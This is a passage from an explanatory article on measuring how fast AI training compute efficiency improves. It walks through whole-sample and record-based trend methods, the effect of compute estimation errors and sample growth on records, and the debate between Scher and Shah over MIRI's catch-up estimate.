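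Researchers also train some models without trying to get the best possible performance from their compute. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* points out that small open models let researchers test ideas about data or training methods at a scale where repeating an experiment takes little compute. A plain baseline can serve its purpose even if it performs far worse than the best model that could be trained with the same compute.

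Inefficiency caused by mistakes tends to disappear as knowledge spreads, while deliberate inefficiency depends on economics. If people use AI more, developers have more reason to train small models for longer, which can raise the average training compute used to reach a given capability even as algorithms improve. A trend fitted to all published models does not distinguish between the two kinds of inefficiency.

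### When the shortfall is random

If the shortfall varies from model to model but has nothing to do with the date or the amount of compute, it mostly makes the estimate less certain, because it scatters models around the trend line. The standard error of the yearly rate, in orders of magnitude, is approximately

σ / (√n × standard deviation of the release dates)

where σ is the standard deviation of the shortfall and n is the number of models.

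Suppose σ is 0.63, as estimated from Mertens and colleagues' data, and the true rate is 3.2× a year. Over four years, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5× to 6.6× with three models a year, and from about 2.5× to 4.1× with 25 models a year. More data narrows the interval around the correct rate, but it can't correct for a shortfall that changes systematically. In that case, a large sample may give a precise but wrong estimate.

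### When the shortfall changes over time

The next example has twelve invented models, three from each of four years, all with the same capability. The figures are base-10 logarithms of training compute.

| Year | Best model | Second | Third | Average shortfall | Average compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 24.6 | 25.2 | 0.6 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 0.5 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 23.0 | 23.4 | 23.8 | 0.4 | 23.4 |
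| 4 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 23.1 | 0.3 | 22.8 |

The best model needs 0.5 orders of magnitude less compute each year, so the frontier improves by 3.2×. Average compute falls by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or 4.0×. The extra 0.1 comes from the other developers catching up. They gain both from the new methods and from correcting old inefficiencies, and a least-squares line through all twelve models combines these gains.

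If the gaps run in the opposite order, the average shortfall widens from 0.3 in Year 1 to 0.6 in Year 4. The best models stay the same and the frontier still improves 3.2× a year, but the average compute falls from 24.3 to 23.1, which is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5×. A change of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year in the average shortfall therefore moves the whole-sample rate from the frontier's 3.2× up to 4.0× if the shortfall is narrowing, or down to 2.5× if it is widening. The halving time is six months at 4.0×, a little over seven at the frontier's rate, and nine at 2.5×.

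The average may not keep catching up with the frontier. Once the average shortfall in the first version reaches zero, the average can improve only as fast as the frontier, so a forecast that extrapolated the 4.0× improvement would be too optimistic.

The shortfall can also change when new developers enter the field. Adding one inefficient newcomer with a shortfall of 1.2 to Year 4 in the table lowers the fitted rate from 4.0× to 3.4×, even though no existing developer has become worse.

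### When small runs are worse tuned than large ones

The shortfall may also depend on the amount of compute. A student's small training run may get little tuning, while a company about to spend millions of dollars on a run has a strong reason to choose the settings carefully. Larger models would then do better because of both their extra compute and their better tuning, and the fitted effect of compute would include both.

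To see the effect on the rate, write a model's capability as

score = 0.17 × (ln C − s) + 0.30 × year + constant

where s is the shortfall in natural logarithms. The numbers are close to the estimates of 0.168 and 0.297 that Ho and colleagues obtained in their 2025 work on capability scores. If s is unrelated to compute, a year of progress is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.30/0.17), so the rate is 5.8× a year.

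Suppose instead that s falls by 0.18 for each unit that ln C rises, so a model with ten times the compute has a shortfall factor about 1.5 times smaller. The fitted slope on compute becomes 0.17 × 1.18, or 0.20. Yearly progress is still 0.30, so the rate falls to e^(0.30/0.20), or 4.5×. The fitted slope overstates how much compute helps, so the same yearly progress seems to replace less compute.

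If tuning instead depends on how large a run is relative to others that year, and typical compute grows fivefold a year, then using the inflated slope also attributes 0.03 × ln 5, or about 0.05, of each year's progress to compute. The rate then falls to 3.5×.

Ho and colleagues found a similar effect in real data, but with a different cause. They got their main slope, 0.168, by comparing models within the same family, such as Meta's LLaMA 2, which share algorithms and training data. When they drew one line through all models with known compute, the slope rose to 0.22, because later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. The higher slope reduced yearly progress at the capability frontier from 0.297 to 0.21, about the drop expected from fivefold growth in compute, and lowered the rate from about 6× to 2.7× a year. The LLaMA 3.1 family had an unusually low slope of 0.12,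 which raised the rate to about 20×.

Some evidence suggests that small runs waste more compute than large ones, but it isn't clear that they always do. The advantage of the best optimizers over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times to 1.1 times between the smallest and largest models that Wen and colleagues trained, so staying with AdamW wastes a larger share of a small run's compute. That effect alone would raise a slope of 0.17 only to about 0.18. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, small developers were less efficient than each of the ten major developers, although the difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

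The same regression gives a steeper slope for smaller models. Among the major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.10 in the smaller half of their models and by 0.47 in the larger half. The estimated rate of efficiency improvement depends heavily on this slope. In the larger half, models from the last of three release periods scored 0.80 higher in log-odds than models from the first, at equal compute. With a slope of 0.47, that gain implies a 51-fold reduction in the compute needed for the same performance, but with a slope of 1.10 the reduction would be only about fivefold. Better tuning of larger runs could partly explain the steep slope among smaller models, though the flatter slope among larger models may partly reflect poor compute estimates for the largest proprietary models.

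Other evidence suggests that larger models waste more compute. Developers with larger models seemed less efficient than their peers, perhaps because they can repeat a small run many times but not a huge one, though this result was not statistically significant either. Outdated designs can also waste more compute at larger scale, as LSTMs did compared with transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A sample with many LSTMs would make compute look less useful than it is and the fitted rate of progress too fast. The same experiments suggest that using SGD instead of the newer optimizer Adam multiplies the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, so it shouldn't bias the slope.

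### Has the gap narrowed or widened?

None of these studies tracks the average shortfall year by year. The indirect evidence since 2022 leans towards a widening gap, but not strongly.

Mertens and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, a factor of 50. The average efficiency gain shared by all developers was only 7.5-fold. If both figures were accurate and covered the same period, the average gap between published models and the most efficient ones would have grown almost sevenfold. With small developers included, the least compute fell by a factor of nearly 8,000, so the gap would have grown far more.

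However, the factor of 50 is probably too high. Nvidia made the efficient model in that comparison, Minitron 4B, by pruning and distilling a larger model, and the figure of 10^21.4 FLOP leaves out the larger model's training. The lowest compute in a sample also tends to fall by chance as more models enter it, even if methods don't improve.

Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the effect of compute on scores had changed. If small runs had been catching up with large ones, the effect should have shrunk. The slope was 0.64 in the first period and slightly steeper in the two later periods, by 0.13 and 0.16, but the standard errors were larger than these changes. The results show no sign of catching up, but they can't rule it out.

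Developers increasingly choose to train small models for longer, which would widen the gap between the compute published models use and the minimum they need. Better public knowledge about tuning should narrow that gap. Wen and colleagues found that most hyperparameters need no retuning as models grow, and that a formula fitted to smaller runs predicted settings for a 1.2-billion-parameter model almost as good as those from a full search. They published their settings and code, so a small team can now start from a well-tuned recipe without running the search itself.

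## Fitting a trend to record-setting models

A frontier estimate uses only models that improved on best practice. Researchers choose a level of performance, find the least compute any model had needed to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that minimum fell. Anson Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### How the procedure works

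1. Fix a performance level, such as a score of 50.
2. List every model that reaches or exceeds that level, in order of release.
3. Keep the first model, then each later one that used less compute than all the models before it.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. Its slope is the rate for that level.
5. Repeat for other levels.
6. Combine the slopes, usually with a mean or a median.

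Among the six invented models from Alder to Fir, the records at level 50 are Alder and Dogwood, which give a slope of 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. The records at level 60 are Birch and Fir, which give a slope of 0.23. Only Elm reaches 70, so that level has no slope. The mean of the two slopes is 0.41, or 2.6× a year. Adding a level at 55 would lower the result to 2.2×, even though its records are also Birch and Fir, so it adds no information.

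The procedure doesn't need a scaling law because it compares models at roughly equal performance. Researchers therefore don't have to estimate how much extra compute improves a score, a step that causes much of the uncertainty in whole-sample estimates. However, each trend line is fitted to very few models.

The second step also introduces an error. A model that scores 60 counts as needing all of its compute to reach 50, although its developer could have reached 50 with less. The line falls too steeply if such a model comes first, because the series starts too high, and is too shallow if the model comes last.

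### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown avoided that error by training the models themselves. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they fixed the level at AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, where the correct label was among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They then trained later designs from scratch and counted compute only until each one matched AlexNet:

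compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

An epoch is one pass through the training images. For a later design, the measurement counts only the epochs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, even if the design would become far more accurate with further training. Researchers can't usually measure large language models this way, because few developers publish scores from partway through training.

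Of the roughly 15 designs that they tested, six held the record at some point.

| Model | Total reduction in compute | From fewer epochs | From compute per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 11× | 0.38× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11× | 8.2× | 1.35× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21× | 3.8× | 5.5× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 4.5× | 5.5× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44× | 22× | 2.0× |

GoogLeNet used more compute per epoch than AlexNet, but it reached AlexNet's accuracy in so few epochs that it needed 4.3 times less compute overall. By 2019, EfficientNet reached the same accuracy with 44 times less compute than AlexNet used in 2012. This reduction means the compute required halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year.

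The first record affects the result a lot. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, so almost a third of its training went toward the last 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at 62 epochs, the total reduction would have been 30× instead of 44×, and the halving time would have been about 18 months.

The training settings mattered even more. At first, many of the later designs reached AlexNet's accuracy at the 31st epoch, when the standard schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

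Hernandez and Brown still think that 44× is more likely too low than too high. AlexNet was the only one of the designs that had been heavily optimised for this level of accuracy, and their copy of it probably started from better initial settings than the original. The series also begins with AlexNet, so it leaves out any compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods. Every record series has this gap, since no one can observe how much compute a performance level would have taken before any model reached it.

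They found faster progress in machine translation. The transformer matched a design from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving time of about six months. The comparison includes only two models, so it can't show whether progress was steady.

### The choice of level

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate would depend on the chosen accuracy, so they tried a harder target, the 92.9% that a 2015 design called ResNet-50 achieved. The compute needed to reach it fell tenfold in four years, a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy.

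The halving times behind Erdil and Besiroglu's warning about single accuracy levels show where such agreement fails. Their measure of accuracy is stricter because it counts only the model's first guess.

| Accuracy (first guess) | Halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

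Most of the change in halving time comes in the last four percentage points. On this measure, AlexNet scores about 63% and ResNet-50 about 76%, so both of Hernandez and Brown's targets lie where the halving time barely changes. The best models trained without extra data had reached only about 87%, so the last row is also an extrapolation. The warning applies mainly to levels close to the best performance so far, which are often the levels people care about most and have the fewest records.

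### Language models from 2023 to 2025

Using many levels avoids depending on any one of them. MIRI's December 2025 analysis, by Aaron Scher of its Technical Governance Team, did this for language models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher took training compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was then the plain average of ten tests covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and software tool use. He kept only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rated "confident" or "likely", and corrected a few estimates that looked wrong.

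| Index level | Models at or above it | Records | First and last record | Orders of magnitude a year | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023, Aug 2025 | 1.20 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023, Apr 2024 | 1.85 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023, Jul 2025 | 1.04 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023, Jul 2025 | 0.93 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024, Jul 2025 | 2.32 | 210× | 9 |
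| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024, Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025, Sep 2025 | 1.41 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025, Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025, Sep 2025 | 4.48 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025, Sep 2025 | 0.32 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug 2025, Sep 2025 | 1.05 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug 2025, Sep 2025 | 0.75 | 5.7× | 0 |

The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×, so the compute needed halves about every three months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, using judgement to give more weight to levels with many records and none to levels from 50 up. That mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which is the source of the "60×" in the title.

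The gap between 16× and 57× is mostly due to level 45. Without it, the same weights give 25× a year. The records at level 45 span less than seven months, during which the fitted line falls about 300-fold, equivalent to 30,000× a year. They start with xAI's Grok 3, which used an exceptional amount of compute, and commenters disputed how much this one model affected the result.

The result also depends on how the slopes are averaged. Scher averaged them in orders of magnitude, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the yearly factors. The arithmetic mean of the factors would be about 2,500× a year, nearly all of it from level 45.

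The twelve slopes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the levels share many models. GPT-4 scored 21.5 and is the first record at levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, because the dataset has no earlier model with both a score and a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, scored 8.3 but had no compute estimate. GPT-4 was far more capable than level 5 requires, so the lowest series probably start too high, which is one reason Scher gave the two lowest levels less weight. Three series also end on the same day in July 2025, and five end on the same day in September.

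As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and scored higher when it could reason at length before answering. This 11-fold reduction in training compute is equivalent to about 46× a year.

However, the newer model wrote about seven times as many tokens during the tests, so part of the computation moved from training to use. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole reduction in training computation, because the base versions of the two models, which lack this extra training, also performed about equally well.

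After considering other studies, Scher estimated 20× for the recent past and the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, rather than adopting either headline figure. One of those studies, by Ho and colleagues in 2025, applied nearly the same method in an appendix and found a median of about 10×.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's analysis measures "catch-up progress", or how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once a developer has reached it. Measuring this requires only release dates, test scores and compute estimates.

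Progress at the most capable end is a different quantity. It is how much algorithmic advances improve the strongest models for a given growth in compute. Measuring it requires a comparison with models that no one trained. Hernandez and Brown, for example, imagined scaling up the methods of 2012 until they matched the best systems of 2018. To estimate how such models would perform, researchers have to train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

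Efficiency may improve faster when developers are catching up to an existing capability than when they are reaching a new one. A capable model can write training text for a smaller one or act as its teacher in distillation. Competitors also learn from its release that the capability is possible, and some of the methods may spread. But efficiency could instead improve faster among the strongest models. If additional compute brings them only small gains, their further progress may depend heavily on better algorithms.

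Distillation shows why the two rates shouldn't be interchanged. Scher included distilled models, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones, whereas Ho and colleagues left them out of their main analysis. Including them makes sense for predicting when a second developer will have enough compute to match a known capability. But as Epoch AI points out, learning from an existing model reduces the compute needed to reproduce its abilities without giving anyone access to more advanced ones. A 60× catch-up rate therefore doesn't mean that algorithms alone make the strongest models 60 times more compute-efficient every year.

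### The forecast for September 2026

Scher also made a testable forecast. It started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out on 29 September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and, in Scher's data, scored 65.9 on the index. Scher predicted that a year later, the least compute used to train any model with a score of 65 would be around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

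In the comments, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, instead forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Shah expected even this to overstate true catch-up progress, because developers increasingly optimise models for the tests, test questions leak into training data, and newer models do more reasoning when they answer.

The date has passed, but no one seems to have published the outcome. The index has also changed, so looking for a model that scores 65 today would give the wrong answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version Scher used ran only until December 2025. Version 4.0 replaced three of the ten tests in January 2026, and several more revisions followed before the end of September. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark...* reported that version 4.0 alone lowered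 the top score from 73 to 50. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that differences between versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

A fairer check compares models on the same version. One candidate is Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B from February 2026, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B |
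|---|---|---|
| Index, version 4.0 | 32.9 | 37.1 |
| Index, version 4.1 | 25.4 | 30 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 144 | 144 |

The first row comes from copies of the index data in Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* and Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)*. The second combines LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* with Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*. The third comes from Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* and *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. The smaller model does at least as well as the larger one on all three measures.

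A model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp may not score 65 on the old index, though. LLMBase lists DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's results on all ten of the old tests, and they average 57, not the 65.9 Scher gives. Scher's figure may be for another V3.2 release.

Dataconomy lists seven of the ten results for the Qwen model. To reach an old-style average of 65, the model would need to average about 86% on the remaining three tests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp averaged 84% on those three, so the Qwen model was probably very close to the forecast's threshold.

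Its training compute is harder to estimate. Alibaba shared little about the training data beyond calling it "significantly larger", according to *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers*. If Alibaba trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Qwen3 models, the total would be 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13), or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is above both central forecasts but inside both intervals. With more than about 55 trillion tokens, the total would be above Shah's interval.

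At best, this gives an upper limit on the compute needed, since another model may have reached the same level with less by September. The evidence is consistent with a substantial fall in the compute needed, but it can't show whether Scher or Shah was closer.

### Records per parameter

Records don't have to be in training compute. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, looked for the models that got the most performance out of each parameter. They defined a model's capability density as

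density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 12/4, or 3.

To build the reference, Xiao and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 800 million parameters, all with the same design and training text. They first fitted a scaling law that predicts a model's loss on the correct answers to test questions from its size and amount of training text. Models this small score close to chance on the tests, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts score from loss. Running both steps backwards converts any score into a loss and then into a number of parameters, assuming the reference model was trained on a trillion tokens.

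They applied this to 29 open models released since Meta's first LLaMA in February 2023, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They then fitted a line to the highest densities over time:

ln(maximum density) = A × t + B

With t in days, A was about 0.0073, so the maximum density doubled about every 95 days (ln(2)/0.0073). The headline figure of 3.3 months comes from rounding A down to 0.007. The maximum density grew about 12-fold to 14-fold a year.

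Because density puts models of all abilities on one scale, this method needs only one trend line instead of one for each performance level. But the density estimates then depend on the reference curve, which Xiao and colleagues had to extend from models below a billion parameters to models hundreds of times larger. The most capable models also don't necessarily set density records. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models of its time, but smaller models had higher densities. One of the densest was MiniCPM-3-4B, which came from the same research team and supplied the training text for the reference models.

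The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covers 51 models up to April 2025 and finds a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about 11× a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. The rate changed little from the earlier version, although the journal version covers almost twice as many models.

The rise in density still isn't comparable with a 16× or 60× fall in training compute, because density doesn't account for how much text a model trained on. The first LLaMA models trained on at most 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better data. When a developer halves a model's parameters and makes up for it with more text, density doubles, but training compute rises by about 20%.

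A model can also set a record for training compute without a high density. Minitron 4B, the record-setter in Mertens and colleagues' data, may be an example. Xiao and colleagues tested a related Minitron, made by pruning and distilling Llama 3.1 8B, and found it had a lower density than the original.

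## How errors, outliers and sample size affect records

A record is the lowest compute figure so far, so a single underestimate can set one. Underestimates and overestimates roughly cancel out in a trend fitted to all models, but not in one fitted to records, because an overestimate usually just drops the model from the record series.

### Which errors stay in the series

Suppose three models reach the same level a year apart, with true training compute of 10^24, 10^23.5 and 10^23 FLOP. All three set records, and the compute needed falls by a factor of 3.2 (0.5 orders of magnitude) a year. Now suppose one of the three compute figures is wrong by a factor of four (0.6 orders of magnitude).

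| Wrong figure | Error | Models that appear to set records | Orders of magnitude a year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | All three | 0.5 | 3.2× |
| First | Too high | All three | 0.8 | 6.3× |
| First | Too low | First and third | 0.2 | 1.6× |
| Second | Too high | First and third | 0.5 | 3.2× |
| Second | Too low | First and second | 1.1 | 13× |
| Third | Too high | First and second | 0.5 | 3.2× |
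| Third | Too low | All three | 0.8 | 6.3× |

Overestimating the compute of the second or third model doesn't change the trend here, because that model no longer sets a record and the other two still lie on the true line. Underestimating it makes the trend too steep. The first model sets a record whatever its compute, so an overestimate stays in the series and makes the trend too steep, while an underestimate makes it too shallow. If all six errors are equally likely, the average slope is 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, or 4.5× a year instead of the true 3.2×.

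The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the item's value the most. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in any choice based on uncertain estimates. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) calculates that among ten bidders, one with a perfect estimate wins only about once in 500 auctions, because the other nine must all guess too low. Likewise, among ten equally efficient models, one with an exactly correct compute figure would hold the record only if the other nine figures were all too high.

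Errors in compute figures can be large. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, which documents the database that MIRI used, gives 90% intervals of a factor of 3 either way for "confident" figures, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. If the errors are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviations are about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 orders of magnitude. A figure is usually close to the truth if the developer published the model's size and the amount of training text. Otherwise Epoch AI may have to estimate it from the number of chips, the training time and an assumed share of the chips' peak speed, typically 30–50%. An error shared by every model leaves the slope unchanged, and only errors that differ between models create false records.

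A small model can also set a record by luck if an error in its test score lifts it past a given level. In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) imagine programs that guess the results of 20 coin flips. A single program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 90% right, but with 1,000 programs there is an 18% chance that at least one will. AI benchmarks usually have far more than 20 questions, so pure luck matters less.

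### More models, lower records

Even if nobody improves anything, the record falls as more models appear. Suppose ten equally efficient models come out each year, and their compute figures have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The expected record is then

average log(compute) − 0.3 × m_n

where n is the number of models so far and m_n is how far the best of n random draws lies from the mean, in standard deviations. A University of Washington table puts m_n at 1.54 for 10 draws. For 40 draws it is 2.16, which is half the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws in SPC for Excel's *Control Chart Constants*.

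The next table compares a steady ten models a year with a field that publishes 10, 20, 30 and then 40.

| End of year | Models so far, steady field | Record below average (orders of magnitude) | Models so far, growing field | Record below average (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.46 | 10 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.56 | 30 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.61 | 60 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.65 | 100 | 0.75 |

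In the steady field, the record improves by 0.19 orders of magnitude in three years, or 1.15× a year. In the growing field, it improves by 0.29, or 1.25× a year. With errors twice as large, as for "likely" figures, the rates would be about 1.3× and 1.6×. Real differences in efficiency have a similar effect, because more attempts make it more likely that one developer happens to get everything right, even if nobody has discovered anything new.

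Physicists and statisticians have studied the same problem in sport and climate data. Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that, if nothing improves, the chance of a new record in a given year equals that year's share of all entries so far. In Year 4, that chance is 25% for the steady field and 40% for the growing one. Krug also describes Yang's analysis of Olympic records, which estimated that the population supplying the athletes grew about 8% between Games. Growth at that rate would give each Games only about a 7% chance of a new record in the long run, far too low to explain how often records fell.

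That argument is harder to make for AI because the field grows much faster. If the number of new models doubled every year, about half of all years would bring a new record even without any progress. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and the count accelerates in all of its scenarios.

The number of records is therefore weak evidence of progress. Even with no improvement, n models should produce 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n records on average. For the nine performance levels that Scher gave any weight in MIRI's analysis, that is about four records per level, and the actual average was about six. The size of the falls is better evidence, because a drift of 1.15× or 1.25× a year is far smaller than MIRI's median rate of 16×.

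Fast progress also reduces the drift. If best practice improves tenfold a year, older models soon become too inefficient to hold the record, so the record depends mainly on the latest models. With a steady ten models a year, luck then lifts each year's record by about the same amount, which hardly affects the slope. Growth from 10 to 40 models a year would still add about 1.15× a year to the measured trend.

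Chance matters more at the start of a series. The calculation above starts from the best of ten models, but a real series starts from one. Going from a single model to the best of ten lowers the expected record by 0.46 orders of magnitude, almost threefold, and a series can reach ten models within months. At level 30 of MIRI's index, 31 models appeared in about nine months. If they had all been equally efficient, with errors of 0.3 orders of magnitude, chance alone would have lowered the expected record by 0.62 orders of magnitude, compared with a fall of about 0.87 in the fitted line.

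This comparison probably exaggerates the role of error, because many of the models are open and have well-documented compute. Real progress also leaves fewer models that could set a record. Still, chance could explain a good part of the trend at a level with many models and a short history. Methods that explicitly model random error are meant to separate chance from real progress.

### Wrong entries and influential models

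Compute errors had a large effect on early versions of MIRI's analysis. Those versions gave rates such as 200× a year, partly because Epoch AI's database listed the wrong compute for a few models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B. Scher found the errors by checking models that strongly affected the trend lines. This kind of check is good at removing false records, but it is likely to miss a true record-setter whose compute is overestimated, because that model doesn't affect the line.

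Scher also tried stricter and looser filters. Using only "confident" figures gave a weighted mean of 47× a year and a median of 13×, compared with 57× and 16× in the main analysis. Using every available figure gave a weighted mean of 55× and a median of 70×. The somewhat lower rates under the strict filter suggest that errors may inflate the trend, but this evidence is weak because the filter also changes which models start each series.

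A leave-one-out test measures how much each result depends on a single model. Scher removed each record-setter in turn, recalculated the records from all the remaining models, and refitted the line. Recalculating the records is necessary because another model may become a record-setter when one is removed.

| Index level | Records | Original slope | Lowest slope | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
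| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 0.06 | 7.01 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 1.70 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 3.98 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 0.93 | 4.22 |
| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 3.52 | 5.32 |

Level 20 is fairly stable, with slopes from 0.89 to 1.52 orders of magnitude a year, or about 8× to 33×. Level 10 has only three records, and removing one of them can give a rate from 1.15× (a slope of 0.06) to ten million times a year. The low figure probably comes from removing GPT-4, because the level 10 series also had a slope of 0.06 when Scher used only "confident" figures, which left GPT-4 out and started the series in July 2023.

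At every level except 10, the slope stays at 0.89 or higher whichever record is removed. Scher concluded that outliers are not the main reason for the fast rates. The test supports that for single outliers, but it can't detect a general bias towards favourable errors. When a record with a favourable error is removed, the model that replaces it is the lowest of those left, so its error is probably favourable too. A line fitted to a high quantile of the data would depend less on any one model.

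GPT-4's compute figure needs particular caution because GPT-4 is the first model in the four lowest series, and an overestimate there would stay in the data. The figure passed Scher's filter as at least "likely", but Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" figure, based on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time.

### The dispute over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B

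Rohin Shah, who also made the rival forecast for September 2026, objected that two models, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, drove MIRI's result. Many people believe their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. If such a model is the first to reach a level, the next developer can easily match it with much less compute. Shah expected the method to give rates similar to those in earlier work if these two models were excluded.

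Shah accepted that catching up with Grok or Llama might be that fast, but wanted a separate estimate for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. A single average across both groups might not be accurate for either.

Scher replied that Llama 3.1-405B sets a record only at level 25, where it lies on the trend and isn't the most influential model. Grok 3 has more influence, but the slope at level 45 is still 3.5 orders of magnitude a year without it. Levels 30, 35 and 40 don't depend on either model, and their rates are 16× to 26× a year. When Scher reran the whole analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×.

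Shah conceded that the original claim was wrong and that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress. But Shah still thought the weighted mean fell a lot, from 1.76 to 1.64 orders of magnitude, for a change that removed only two models, and suspected that Grok 3 alone caused the drop. The leave-one-out results support this. Removing Grok 3 lowers the slope at level 45 by 0.96, and that level has 8 of the 68 points of weight, so the mean falls by about 0.11, which is nearly the whole change. Shah preferred the median because outliers affect it less.

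Shah also said that EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a very small model from the South Korean company LG, was important for the line at level 25, but couldn't explain its result. So questionable points can affect the end of a series as well as the start.

The rerun also didn't resolve Shah's broader objection that the method gives very different answers depending on choices that shouldn't matter much. With only "confident" figures, the rates for individual levels range from 1.15× to about 19,000× a year. When Scher included less certain figures, Grok 4 entered the data and the rate at level 50 rose from 2.1× to more than 10^16× a year. Scher agreed that no one should be confident in the exact number, but argued that most of the results were still well above 3×.

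The rerun is good evidence that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B don't explain the gap between 3× and 16×. It is much weaker evidence for the weighted mean, because the slope at level 45 remains extremely steep even without Grok 3. The records at that level span less than seven months, so an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude in the first or last one can change the slope by about 0.5 orders of magnitude per year. At level 20, where the records span 28 months, the same error changes it by only about 0.13.

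### Missing proprietary models

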